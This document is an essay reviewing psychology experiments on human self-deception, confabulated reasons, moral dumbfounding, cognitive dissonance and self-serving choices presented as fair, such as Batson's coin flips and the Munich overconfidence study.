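However, the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. If the computer is equally likely to pick any probability, an answer that is off by *e* lowers her chance of winning by *e*²/2. Overstating by 20 percentage points lowers her chance by 2 points, which costs her 6 cents on average, and overstating by 4 points costs about a quarter of a cent. The payment therefore gives people a slight reason not to exaggerate, but it would hardly deter anyone who had another motive for exaggerating a little.

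### Overconfidence in Munich

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, used this method with 288 people in Munich. The participants took a ten-minute intelligence test of 15 visual puzzles, and the computer ranked each of them against three anonymous others. Half of them, the contestants, then learned that they could earn €15 later by convincing "employers," in brief face-to-face meetings, that they had ranked in the top two of their group of four. The other half heard nothing about the meetings. Everyone then privately reported how likely they thought they were to be in the top two. The researchers stressed in the instructions that no other participant would ever see the answer.

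The contestants gave themselves a 62.0% chance on average, and the uninformed group 57.8%. Since half of all participants were in the top two, accurate answers would have averaged about 50%. The uninformed group was overconfident by nearly 8 points, and the prospect of persuading someone added about 4 more. The experiment tests only those additional 4 points, though a follower of Trivers could say that the other 8 come from a lifetime of trying to impress others.

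That part was barely statistically significant. If the prospect of the meetings had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still have turned up about one time in twenty (P = 0.049). The result also depended on one member of the uninformed group, who reported a 5% chance. Without that person, the difference is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Schwardmann and van der Weele point out that this person wasn't in the top two, and that Trivers's theory predicts more of this realism among people who have nobody to persuade. That is a reasonable defense, but the experiment still needs repeating.

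They repeated it with 400 people and found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%, which would be much less likely to arise by chance (P = 0.006). They also looked for other motives that might have produced the difference, such as wanting to feel less guilty about lying, enjoying the expectation of a good result, or wanting to look consistent to the experimenter, but found no evidence for any of them.

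### Whether confidence persuades

Confident people might do well in interviews because they are also more attractive or outgoing, so Schwardmann and van der Weele varied confidence at random to test whether it helps. Before the meetings, they showed each contestant a ball that a computer had drawn from one of two virtual urns. The urn for contestants in the top two held 15 black balls and 5 red ones, and the urn for everyone else held 15 red and 5 black. Contestants knew what each urn held, so a black ball was evidence that they were in the top two, but a quarter of the balls in each urn were misleading.

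By Bayes' rule, a contestant who had given himself a 62% chance should have raised it to about 83% after seeing a black ball and lowered it to about 35% after a red one. Among people who had done equally well on the test, who went into the meetings more confident therefore depended on luck.

The meetings resembled speed dating. When a bell rang, the contestant said one sentence giving the percentage chance that he had been in the top two. The employer then had a few seconds to study his face and body language before moving on. The employers were the people from the uninformed group, and they could win €10 by judging accurately.

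Employers gave contestants who had seen a black ball ratings 5.7 points higher than those of equally good contestants who had seen a red one. Schwardmann and van der Weele estimate that each extra percentage point of private belief raised the employer's estimate by 0.32 points, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.57. The number a contestant stated explains some of this. But private belief still affected employers' estimates among contestants who stated the same number, so employers seem to have picked up on something in the contestants' manner. Trivers would expect this, since a conscious liar can state any number but may not be able to fake the manner of someone who believes it.

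However, the contestants who saw a black ball weren't deceiving themselves, because they had real, if imperfect, evidence that they had done well. So the experiment shows that sincere confidence is persuasive. Extending that result to self-deceived confidence requires a further inference, although the two presumably feel the same to the person who has them.

The benefit would also have been small. An employer's rating rose by 0.32 points for each extra point of belief, so the extra confidence in the two experiments would have raised it by only one or two points. Being slightly too sure of himself lost a contestant less than a cent on average. In ordinary life, a man who overrates his abilities may take a job he can't do, and the experiments can't show whether self-deception is still worthwhile when mistakes do that much harm.

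Self-deception should help more when listeners are better at catching conscious lies. To test this, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave the employers in a third of the sessions a three-minute tutorial on signs of lying, such as fidgeting and fast breathing. They expected private confidence to matter more in these sessions, but the estimated effect was slightly negative and could easily have been zero. The trained employers seemed instead to recognize real ability, rating contestants who were in the top two about 14 points higher than others who felt and claimed the same confidence.

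These sessions didn't fairly test the theory's prediction, though at face value the result counts against the theory. The randomization of the feedback had failed, and very few contestants saw a misleading ball, so there was almost no way to separate the effect of feeling confident from the effect of having done well.

Von Hippel, who developed the theory with Trivers, co-authored a similar study, *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020). The researchers paid some participants to judge their own test performance accurately and others to convince a group that they had done well. Those who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their performance. When they could gather information about how they had done, they also searched in ways that tended to bring them good news. This suggests one way self-deception could work without anyone storing a hidden truth,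 since people who avoid bad news never learn it. The added confidence may also have made people more persuasive, but Soldà and colleagues call their evidence for this only "suggestive."

### Debaters who believe their assigned side

People may have special reasons to flatter themselves about their intelligence, so the effect may not extend to other subjects. Lawyers and politicians often believe the positions they argue for, but they may have chosen those positions because they already believed them. Competitive debating avoids this problem because the organizers assign the sides at random.

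In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. In each round, the debaters learned the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without doing research. They filled in one survey just before the debate and another just after it, about an hour later.

In the surveys, debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side if true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of border-free travel. Debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, so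 that their opinion of their own skill would not affect the answer. Finally, they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose work favored a side of the motion, choosing among nine possible splits.

After just fifteen minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion rated facts that favored it 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did, and they were 5.9 points more confident that it would win elsewhere. The two sides' donations differed by only a tenth of a step on the nine-step scale, which could easily have been chance.

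The donation result had looked stronger at first. An early version of *Self-Persuasion*, based on two tournaments, reported that debaters became more willing to give to charities aligned with their side of the debate. In a short summary of the early findings, Imperfect Cognitions' *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), the researchers cautioned that more work was needed to confirm them. When the researchers added the two online tournaments, the findings on facts and confidence held up, but online debaters showed no shift in donations before the debate. Some online debaters may have rushed the charity question because it came last and was the most complicated.

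Hearing the other side for an hour did little to bring the debaters' views together. Afterward, the gap in factual beliefs was 5.1 points. At the online tournaments, where the researchers measured confidence both before and after, the gap in confidence rose by about a point. Neither change was statistically significant. The gap in donations grew to a fifth of a step and was now distinguishable from zero. The debaters had been listening, since at the online tournaments they could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side after the debate, up from 2.8 before. When the researchers asked about the facts again at the end of the online qualifying rounds, about 80% of the post-debate gap remained.

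Yet the debates seem to have weakened a different bias. Before debating, debaters rated facts that suited their own politics as 4.6 points more likely to be true than other debaters did. Afterward, the difference was 1.4 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that debating kept reinforcing the bias toward the assigned side, while many debaters had no reason to defend their own politics because they were arguing against them. If so, arguments can change people's beliefs, but they work less well when the listener is defending the belief.

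At the online tournaments, the researchers also varied the prize for an accurate answer between €5 and €50. If debaters had just been giving answers that suited their side, the larger prize should have made them more honest. On factual questions, the gap stayed at about 8 points. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but that drop could have been due to chance. Judges, who answered the same factual questions but had no side to defend, were more accurate. When the prize was €50, the debaters' bias cost them an average of about €2 per answer compared with the judges.

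Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience showed a gap of 4 points on factual beliefs, compared with 10 points for the rest, but they were just as biased about which side would win.

Judges also gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side. This agrees with Trivers's claim that belief makes people more persuasive, though debaters who already believe a position may simply know more arguments for it.

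### Self-deception or one-sided reading

People who have to argue for a position evidently come to believe it more, but not necessarily because believing it would help them persuade anyone. A woman paid by a company to write a leaflet against a new airport might spend the afternoon thinking about noise, traffic and cost, and hardly think about jobs or cheaper flights. By evening she may oppose the airport more strongly just because the arguments against it are the ones she has in mind, even if she never wanted them to be true.

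Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, noted that the self-deception explanation was popular but that nobody had tested it against this sort of alternative. In their experiment, they paid some people to write messages persuading others to support or oppose a social issue, and paid other people only to summarize the arguments for or against it. Both groups had to think about one side's arguments, but only the first had to persuade anyone.

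Both persuaders and summarizers may change their beliefs because of the arguments they deal with. If persuaders also change theirs because believing would help them persuade, they should change more than summarizers, and the difference measures the effect of that motive. If both groups change equally, the motive has no effect, and exposure to one side's arguments is enough to explain the change.

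Zhang and Rand published their findings in 2025 under the title *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*. Little and Nunnari (2025) report in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that paying people to attend to one side's information had a similar effect to giving them a position to argue for. This result seriously weakens the debating study as evidence for Trivers. In that study, Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters were biased partly because they put more effort into arguments for their own side, and they suggest that the debaters failed to allow for this when they judged the facts.

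The result doesn't rule out self-deception in everyday life, because the experimenters decided which side each summarizer would work on. Outside the laboratory, people mostly choose what to read and whom to listen to, and a wish to persuade may lead them to choose one side, as it seems to have led Soldà's participants to look for good news about their scores. If the motive works by influencing which evidence people select, it would have no further effect in an experiment that had already selected the evidence for them.

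One-sided arguments are also a less obvious explanation for the Munich experiments, because contestants had no arguments to read and only one sentence to say. They may still have spent a few moments recalling the puzzles they had solved and forgotten the ones they had not. An experimenter could test this by asking another group to list reasons for thinking they had done well, without giving them anyone to convince.

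Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 Americans to write arguments for or against real ballot measures, with a bonus for being persuasive. Everyone read four pieces of information about each measure, but some learned which side they would argue before reading and others only afterward. A person who weighs evidence rationally should reach the same conclusion from the same information in either order.

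Among people who learned their side after reading the information, those who argued for a measure were afterwards 7.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against it. Learning the side first widened this gap by 4.7 points, so people apparently read the information differently when they knew what they would have to defend. But about 60% of the wider gap was present even among people who read everything before learning their side, which suggests that writing the argument caused much of it.

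A 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and others had found the same kind of order effect in a mock lawsuit. Negotiators who learned their side before reading the case disagreed more about what a fair settlement would be than those who learned it afterward. A 2019 replication found the effect, but only about half as large.

Little and Nunnari's result fits fairly well with Zhang and Rand's, though the two may seem to contradict each other. Someone who knows she will have to argue for a measure has a practical reason to look for points in its favor, just as someone with a summary to write does. She could pay closer attention to those points without wishing they were true. Her reading would be biased and serve a purpose, but whether to call it self-deception depends on whether self-deception requires that the purpose include believing the conclusion.

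In a companion experiment where nobody had to argue, Little and Nunnari told people which party's politicians supported each measure, either before or after showing them a reason for or against it. An endorsement from a person's own party raised support by about 12 points, but the effect was no larger when the endorsement came before the reason. Unlike having to argue, party loyalty didn't seem to change how people interpreted the evidence, at least on these fairly obscure measures.

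### Temporary incentives and lasting drives

In each of these experiments, the experimenters or the tournament gave participants a goal, such as earning €15 or winning, and the researchers measured whether beliefs shifted to suit it. They didn't measure whether the participants' own goals changed. The results are consistent with Hume's view that reason serves the passions, but experiments designed this way were unlikely to show reasoning changing people's goals.

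The participants also knew what their goals were. A contestant in Munich knew that he wanted the €15, even if he didn't notice that it had made him more confident. Trivers's more ambitious claim is that people hide their motives from themselves, which is very different from overestimating a score on a ten-minute test. The experiments also can't show that natural selection favored self-deception, since people could learn from experience that confidence helps and make a habit of it.

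Donations were these studies' closest measure of what people care about, and they changed less than beliefs did. Before the debates, having politics that matched a motion shifted donations by almost four tenths of a step, about four times as much as being assigned to argue for it. Giving away a few euros of a researcher's money is a weak test of values, but the result suggests that arguing for a cause for an hour changes what people think is true more readily than what they are willing to support. A debater who argues for five unfamiliar positions over a weekend might come to half believe each of them and still want to win just as much in every round.

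## Experiments on reasons made up after the fact

The claim that people revise their goals by reflecting on them depends heavily on their being right about why their goals changed. That is hard to check in everyday life, but in a laboratory an experimenter can control what causes a choice and compare that cause with the reason people give.

### Reports of one's own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

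In another of their studies, 81 students memorized a list of word pairs and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon," for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, pairs like this doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

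Nisbett and Wilson also showed students one of two filmed interviews with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version said these traits had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made them dislike the traits.

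Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually can't observe what causes their judgments. When asked for a cause, people infer a plausible one, much as an outsider would. The best evidence comes from an experiment with a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Cutting a passage about a baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene. Yet 86% of the students who read the passage said it had made the scene more moving. Students who read the shorter version predicted almost exactly the same, so having read the passage gave people no better idea of its effect on them.

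This theory allows that people are often right about their reasons, because the plausible cause is often the real one. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. Some of the reasons may have been correct. If the word pairs raised the expected answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave such an answer after learning the pair would have given it anyway, and some of them may really have liked the box. Critics have also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report.

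People had little to gain from being wrong about stockings or detergent. They can therefore rationalize simply because they don't know the cause and can easily think of a reasonable guess, without deceiving themselves in Trivers's sense.

### Split-brain patients

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found an even clearer case in patients whose surgeons had treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibers between the two halves of the brain. In most people, only the left half can speak. Each half sees the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, so with the fibers cut, an experimenter can show something to the half that can't speak without the other half seeing it.

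In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage patient known as P.S. They flashed a picture of a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which goes with snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had seen his hand pointing at the shovel but not the snowy scene, yet he gave a sensible explanation with no sign that he was guessing. Gazzaniga later called the system that produces such explanations "the interpreter."

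There is little doubt about the real cause here, but the evidence comes from very few people, whose brains had been through years of seizures and then major surgery. The speaking half of P.S.'s brain also could not get the information it needed, whereas a shopper choosing stockings could in principle have noticed that she was drawn to the right. To find out whether healthy people do the same thing, researchers needed a way to make someone explain a choice they had definitely not made.

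### Choice blindness

Stage magicians already used a similar technique, called forcing. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* explains that the performer makes a spectator pick a particular option, and the spectator reports having chosen freely. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used sleight of hand to change the outcome after people had chosen. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and handed over the one the participant had rejected. The participant then had to explain the choice.

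Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even when Johansson and colleagues included people who said afterward that they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%. Participants noticed more often when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had, which can't have caused their original choice. A man might say he had chosen a woman for her dark hair when he had picked the blonde. But in other cases people seemed to remember their real reason, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled.

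Johansson and colleagues describe a "radical reading" of their results, in which the similarity between the two sets of explanations casts doubt even on the reasons people give for choices they really made. This reading goes further than the experiment supports, because a person who is handed a photograph and believes he chose it may just look at it and say what he likes about the face. The experiment shows that people can give a fluent explanation without knowing the cause, but not how often they do so when nobody has tricked them.

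The effect occurs with tastes as well as faces. When Hall and his colleagues (2010) switched samples of jam and tea, people detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people also come to like the rejected option more just after receiving and defending it. This suggests that people sometimes adopt the preferences they invent, which fits Cushman's view that made-up reasons can be useful to the people who make them up.

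### Defending the opposite moral opinion

Opinions about faces and jam may be unusually weak, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the trick on moral views in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people walking through a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Half the participants judged general principles, and the other half judged issues then in the news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper carrying some of the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing altered versions underneath. In the surveillance statement, "forbidden" was now "permitted," but the participant's rating was unchanged. The experimenter asked participants to read three statements aloud,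 two of them reversed, and explain their views.

Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, mostly by saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals. Raters who didn't know the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. People with extreme views on a statement noticed more often, but still missed 31% of reversals when their original rating was 1 or 9.

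Many of these people may have had no real opinion, or they may have had one but trusted their own handwriting more than their memory. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to say that half the population has no view on the main moral issues of the day. They point out that the participants were unknowingly persuading themselves with their own arguments, and they suggest that some of the new opinions might have lasted if the researchers had not revealed the trick, though they didn't test this.

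### Haidt's social intuitionist model

The psychologist Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, built a general theory of moral judgment partly on findings like Nisbett and Wilson's. He argued against the view, then dominant in moral psychology, that people reach moral judgments by reasoning about harm, rights and fairness. In his model, a moral judgment usually comes from an intuition, a sudden feeling that something is good or bad that arrives without any awareness of having weighed evidence. The reasoning comes later, and the person doing it resembles a lawyer building a case more than a judge looking for the truth. The model has six links:

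1. Intuitive judgment. An intuition produces a moral judgment quickly and without effort.
2. Post hoc reasoning. The person searches for arguments that support the judgment already made.
3. Reasoned persuasion. The person gives those arguments to someone else. Haidt thinks they seldom work, and that when they do, it is by triggering a new intuition in the listener and not by the force of their logic.
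4. Social persuasion. The mere fact that friends or allies have made a judgment influences other people's, even if nobody offers an argument. If a friend complains that Robert mistreated her, you may think worse of Robert without hearing his side.
5. Reasoned judgment. Someone reasons to a conclusion "by sheer force of logic" and overrides the first intuition.
6. Private reflection. While thinking about a situation, someone has a new intuition that conflicts with the first, often by imagining another person's position. The stronger intuition may win, or the person may choose between them by applying a principle.

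Four of the six links in Haidt's model can change a judgment, and three of those involve reasoning or reflection, although people often summarize the model as saying that moral reasoning has no effect. He thinks that the first four links account for most moral judgments, and that people rarely override an intuition by reasoning alone, except when the intuition is weak and they have attention to spare. Philosophers may be an exception.

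The links also differ in how well they fit Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions. Persuasion that works by producing a new feeling fits it, and so does most private reflection. Haidt says that reasoned judgment is an exception, but he adds that when such a judgment conflicts with a strong intuition, the intuition usually survives under the surface while the person says something else. On that account, a man might sincerely argue that eating insects is fine and still feel disgusted when served them.

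Haidt presented the model only as a plausible alternative, because much of his evidence came from outside the study of morality. His evidence about moral judgment was largely correlational. In interviews about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, how much people said it would bother them to watch predicted their moral judgments better than their claims about harm did. Haidt had complained that other researchers treated such correlations as causes. He noted that people who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, but that their opposition might have produced the belief. By the same argument, an act might bother someone because she has judged it wrong.

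The experiment on reversed moral opinions poses a different problem for Haidt. It supports his claim that people readily make up reasons for a position they think they hold. But Hall and colleagues ask why the reversed position did not feel wrong to participants if they had strong gut feelings about the issues.

### Moral dumbfounding

Haidt's most famous evidence comes from a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex while on vacation in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it a secret that makes them feel closer. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia about this story. An interviewer played devil's advocate against anyone who condemned the couple. If students mentioned birth defects, he reminded them of the contraception,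 and if they mentioned emotional harm, he reminded them that nobody had suffered any. Many ended up saying they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong, a state the researchers called moral dumbfounding.

The share of students who said that the couple's behavior was acceptable rose from 20% at the start of a short interview to 32% at the end. This suggests that about one in seven of those who first condemned the couple changed their minds, which is more than one might expect if arguments had no effect. Readers of the study usually focus instead on the 68% who still condemned the behavior.

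The study appeared only as a departmental report, and for years it was almost the only evidence for dumbfounding. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) argued that the students had good reasons, which the interviewers had refused to count. Readers don't necessarily believe a story when it says that nobody suffered. When Royzman and colleagues asked 24 students how believable it was that sex would not damage the siblings' relationship, the average answer was 25 on a scale from 0 to 100.

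They then repeated the interview with 28 students. Twenty-one condemned the couple, and none changed their verdict when the interviewer argued against it. Fifteen of the 21 appeared dumbfounded, choosing the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet at the end all 21 said they still couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

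In their last study, Royzman and colleagues counted people as dumbfounded only if they condemned the couple but had no reason left to do so by their own standards. Of 53 students, 14 accepted that the couple's behavior was harmless and also thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 still condemned the couple. In follow-up interviews, one changed her verdict, one gave up the principle about harm, and one said he had only meant to report what society thinks. That left one dumbfounded person out of 53.

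The psychologist Cillian McHugh, with McGann and other colleagues, has defended the original finding. Their 2017 paper, *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, reported dumbfounding rates of 20% and 16% in two versions of a test in which people could admit to having no reason. In a later paper, *Reasons or rationalizations*, they objected that endorsing a reason doesn't show that the judgment depends on it, since a student may accept a respectable reason someone offers for what she already thinks. They also observed that Royzman's follow-up interviews put people under pressure to be consistent, and that four students had seemed dumbfounded before those interviews, which was significantly more than zero.

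McHugh and colleagues therefore set a stricter test for having a reason. In one study, they excluded only people who both mentioned a reason unprompted and later endorsed it. In another, they also checked whether people applied their reason consistently. For instance, someone who condemns the siblings for risking harm to their relationship should also object to other things with a similar risk. Few participants passed, and both studies found some dumbfounded people. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the rate of false exclusions at 50% under Royzman's criteria and less than 10% under its own.

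McHugh and colleagues are right that an endorsed reason may be a rationalization. But their test may dismiss reasons that people really had, because people can be moved by a consideration that they express badly and apply inconsistently. Nisbett and Wilson's results make this more likely. If people are poor judges of what caused their opinions, failing to name a reason is weak evidence that they had none. Royzman and colleagues concede that some students may have already thought the act was wrong and inferred from this that the couple would suffer. Neither team varied people's beliefs about harm to see whether their verdicts changed, so the interviews can't settle whether the belief or the verdict came first.

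McHugh and colleagues suggest that dumbfounding may come from a lack of discussion, without any need for a powerful gut reaction. People learn that certain acts are wrong by seeing others treat them that way, and they seldom hear anyone discuss why, because the subject is taboo. In 2016, a committee of the Scottish parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults, without debating the petitioner's arguments. If McHugh and colleagues are right, people's judgments about incest are a poor guide to how they think about taxes or war, which they argue about constantly.

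### Cognitive dissonance

In the experiments described so far, people made up reasons and mostly kept the judgments they had, or thought they had. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger set out in 1957, people may also change their attitudes to justify what they have done. They feel uncomfortable when they realize that they have done something objectionable without a good enough excuse. They can't undo the act, so they relieve the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so objectionable.

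Researchers usually test this with induced compliance, in which they ask people to write an essay against their own opinion. For example, students who oppose higher tuition fees might have to argue for them. Some students believe they are free to refuse, and others believe they have no choice. Having no choice is an excuse for writing the essay, so the theory predicts that the students who feel free will change their attitudes more. As Nisbett and Wilson point out, citing Harold Kelley, this works only if people misjudge the cause of their own behavior. A student who realized that she wrote the essay because the experimenter had maneuvered her into it would have nothing to justify.

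People in these experiments also seemed not to notice that their opinions had changed. In 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked essay writers what their opinion had been a week earlier, when the researchers first measured it. Those whose opinions had shifted said they had held the new one all along. When the social psychologist Elliot Aronson explained dissonance to his own participants, they typically found it very plausible and said that other people had probably reasoned that way, but that they had not.

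For decades, psychologists treated induced compliance as a reliable effect. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024) coordinated a new test in many laboratories, based on an experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, and reported the results in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Contrary to the main prediction, people who felt free to refuse to write the essay did not change their attitudes significantly more than people who felt they had little choice.

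As expected, people who wrote an essay against their own opinion changed their attitudes significantly more than people who wrote one on a neutral subject, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Investigators at University of Toulouse Detail Findings in Psychological Science* (2024). Writing the essay therefore still seems to have changed people's attitudes, but the feature meant to show that dissonance was the cause made no detectable difference.

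Writing the essay may itself have changed people's attitudes. Someone who writes in favor of higher fees has to think of arguments for them, and Zhang and Rand's work on paid persuaders suggests that spending time on one side's arguments can be enough to shift a person's views. This explanation is simpler than one a defender of Festinger could give, that the people with little choice felt uncomfortable too, perhaps because they knew they could have walked out. If the simpler explanation is right, people thought of the reasons first and changed their attitudes afterward, although the experimenter had decided which reasons they would look for. The part of the effect that survived would then not be a case of people inventing reasons to excuse an act.

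### Misreporting a cause and ignoring an argument

There is strong evidence that people misreport the causes of their judgments. It comes from very different methods and includes cases, such as the swapped photographs and P.S.'s shovel, in which the stated reason can't have been the cause. How often this happens in ordinary life is harder to say, since experimenters looked for situations in which people would go wrong. Whether reasoning affects people's judgments at all is a separate question.

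The other claim is that people's reasoning never alters their judgments, and these experiments weren't designed to test it. Researchers studied influences unrelated to reasoning, such as the position of a pair of stockings, and asked for reasons only after people had made their judgments. A shopper who overlooks the effect of position may still change her mind when a friend tells her that the stockings tear easily. To test the claim, researchers would need to give some people a good argument and others a bad one or none, then compare their judgments. The dumbfounding interviews came closest, but their arguments depended on assurances that most students in Royzman's interviews didn't believe. Even so, one of Royzman's students withdrew her condemnation once she saw that it conflicted with her own principle. She may have been giving in to the interviewer, or she may have been persuaded.

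Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment that shows the difference between the two claims especially clearly. In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing (sending children to schools outside their neighborhoods to achieve racial integration). A week or two later, they formed groups of three students who agreed about busing. They added a fourth to each group who secretly worked for them and came with persuasive arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it, and the opponents became much less opposed.

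The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and reminded them that their answers would be checked. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing. No student said that the discussion had changed his position. The fourth student's persistence may have moved them as much as his arguments, since the design didn't separate the two. But these students were as wrong about the source of their opinions as the people choosing stockings, and they had overlooked a discussion full of reasons.

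## Experiments on selfish choices presented as fair

People gain nothing by misreporting why they chose a pair of stockings, but when money or comfort is at stake, a flattering account of their own conduct lets them take the larger share and still feel fair. To test whether people do this, researchers have given them a chance to favor themselves and a way to make the choice look fair.

### Batson's coin flips

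The psychologist C. Daniel Batson asked students to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant. One task offered a reward and the other was dull. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports three small studies of this kind with 80 female undergraduates. In the first, where nobody mentioned morality, 16 of 20 students gave themselves the rewarded task, but only one said afterward that this had been moral.

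In the second study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin as a fair way to decide. Ten of the 20 students flipped it. Nine of those ten then took the better task, as did nine of the ten who hadn't flipped.

Ten flips of a fair coin can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways. In one of these every student wins, and in ten of them exactly one student loses, so the chance that at least nine would win honestly is

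(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11/1,024 ≈ 1.1%.

Some of the nine probably did win the coin flip. If half of all flippers win and keep the better task, and a fraction *c* of the losers take it anyway, the share who end up with it is ½ + ½*c*. Here that share was 90%, so *c* is 80%, meaning about four out of five losers ignored the coin. This estimate is very rough because there were only ten flippers.

Half the students appeared to use the fair procedure suggested to them, but the suggestion didn't help the other participant. Eighteen of 20 students took the better task, compared with 16 of 20 when nobody had mentioned fairness.

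Students who flipped the coin also rated their conduct as more moral than students who simply took the better task did. In *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) tested whether this was because some of them had won the flip honestly, and found no support for that explanation. They also found no support for the idea that students falsified the result because they weren't thinking about moral standards.

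A student who ignores the coin can keep a good opinion of herself in two ways. She can misperceive what she did, for example by seeing heads and only then deciding that heads meant she had won. Or she can avoid comparing what she did with her standards. In *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* (1999), Batson and other colleagues ruled out the first by clearly labeling the coin. The results were still unfair, so students didn't need to misread the coin to cheat.

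To make students compare their behavior with their standards, the researchers sat some of them in front of a mirror, which tends to make people think about themselves. Among students who flipped the coin facing the mirror, exactly half took the better task. When the mirror faced away, about 85% of flippers took it. But in a further study, self-awareness made students less fair when nothing had reminded them of moral standards before they acted, because they adjusted their standards to fit their behavior. Self-awareness can apparently lead people either to follow their standards or to change them, and these studies were too small to show how often it does each.

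### Choosing not to know

Batson's students had to cheat to get the better task, but Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, gave people an excuse that required no cheating. A chooser picked option A or B for herself and a stranger. In the open version, A paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while B paid each of them $5. 74% of choosers picked B, which cost them $1 and gave the stranger $4 more.

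In the hidden version, a coin flip had already settled which of two sets of payments applied:

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | chooser $6, stranger $1 | chooser $6, stranger $5 |
| Option B | chooser $5, stranger $5 | chooser $5, stranger $1 |

Choosers could click a button to find out for free which set applied. About half didn't click. When interests conflicted, only 37% chose B.

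Someone who doesn't look has a decent argument for choosing A. Under either option, the stranger is equally likely to get $1 or $5, so choosing B would give up a dollar without helping him on average. The selfish choice is refusing to look. A chooser who looks and then does what is best for the stranger gives up 50 cents on average, getting $5.50 instead of $6, and raises the stranger's payoff from an average of $3 to a guaranteed $5.

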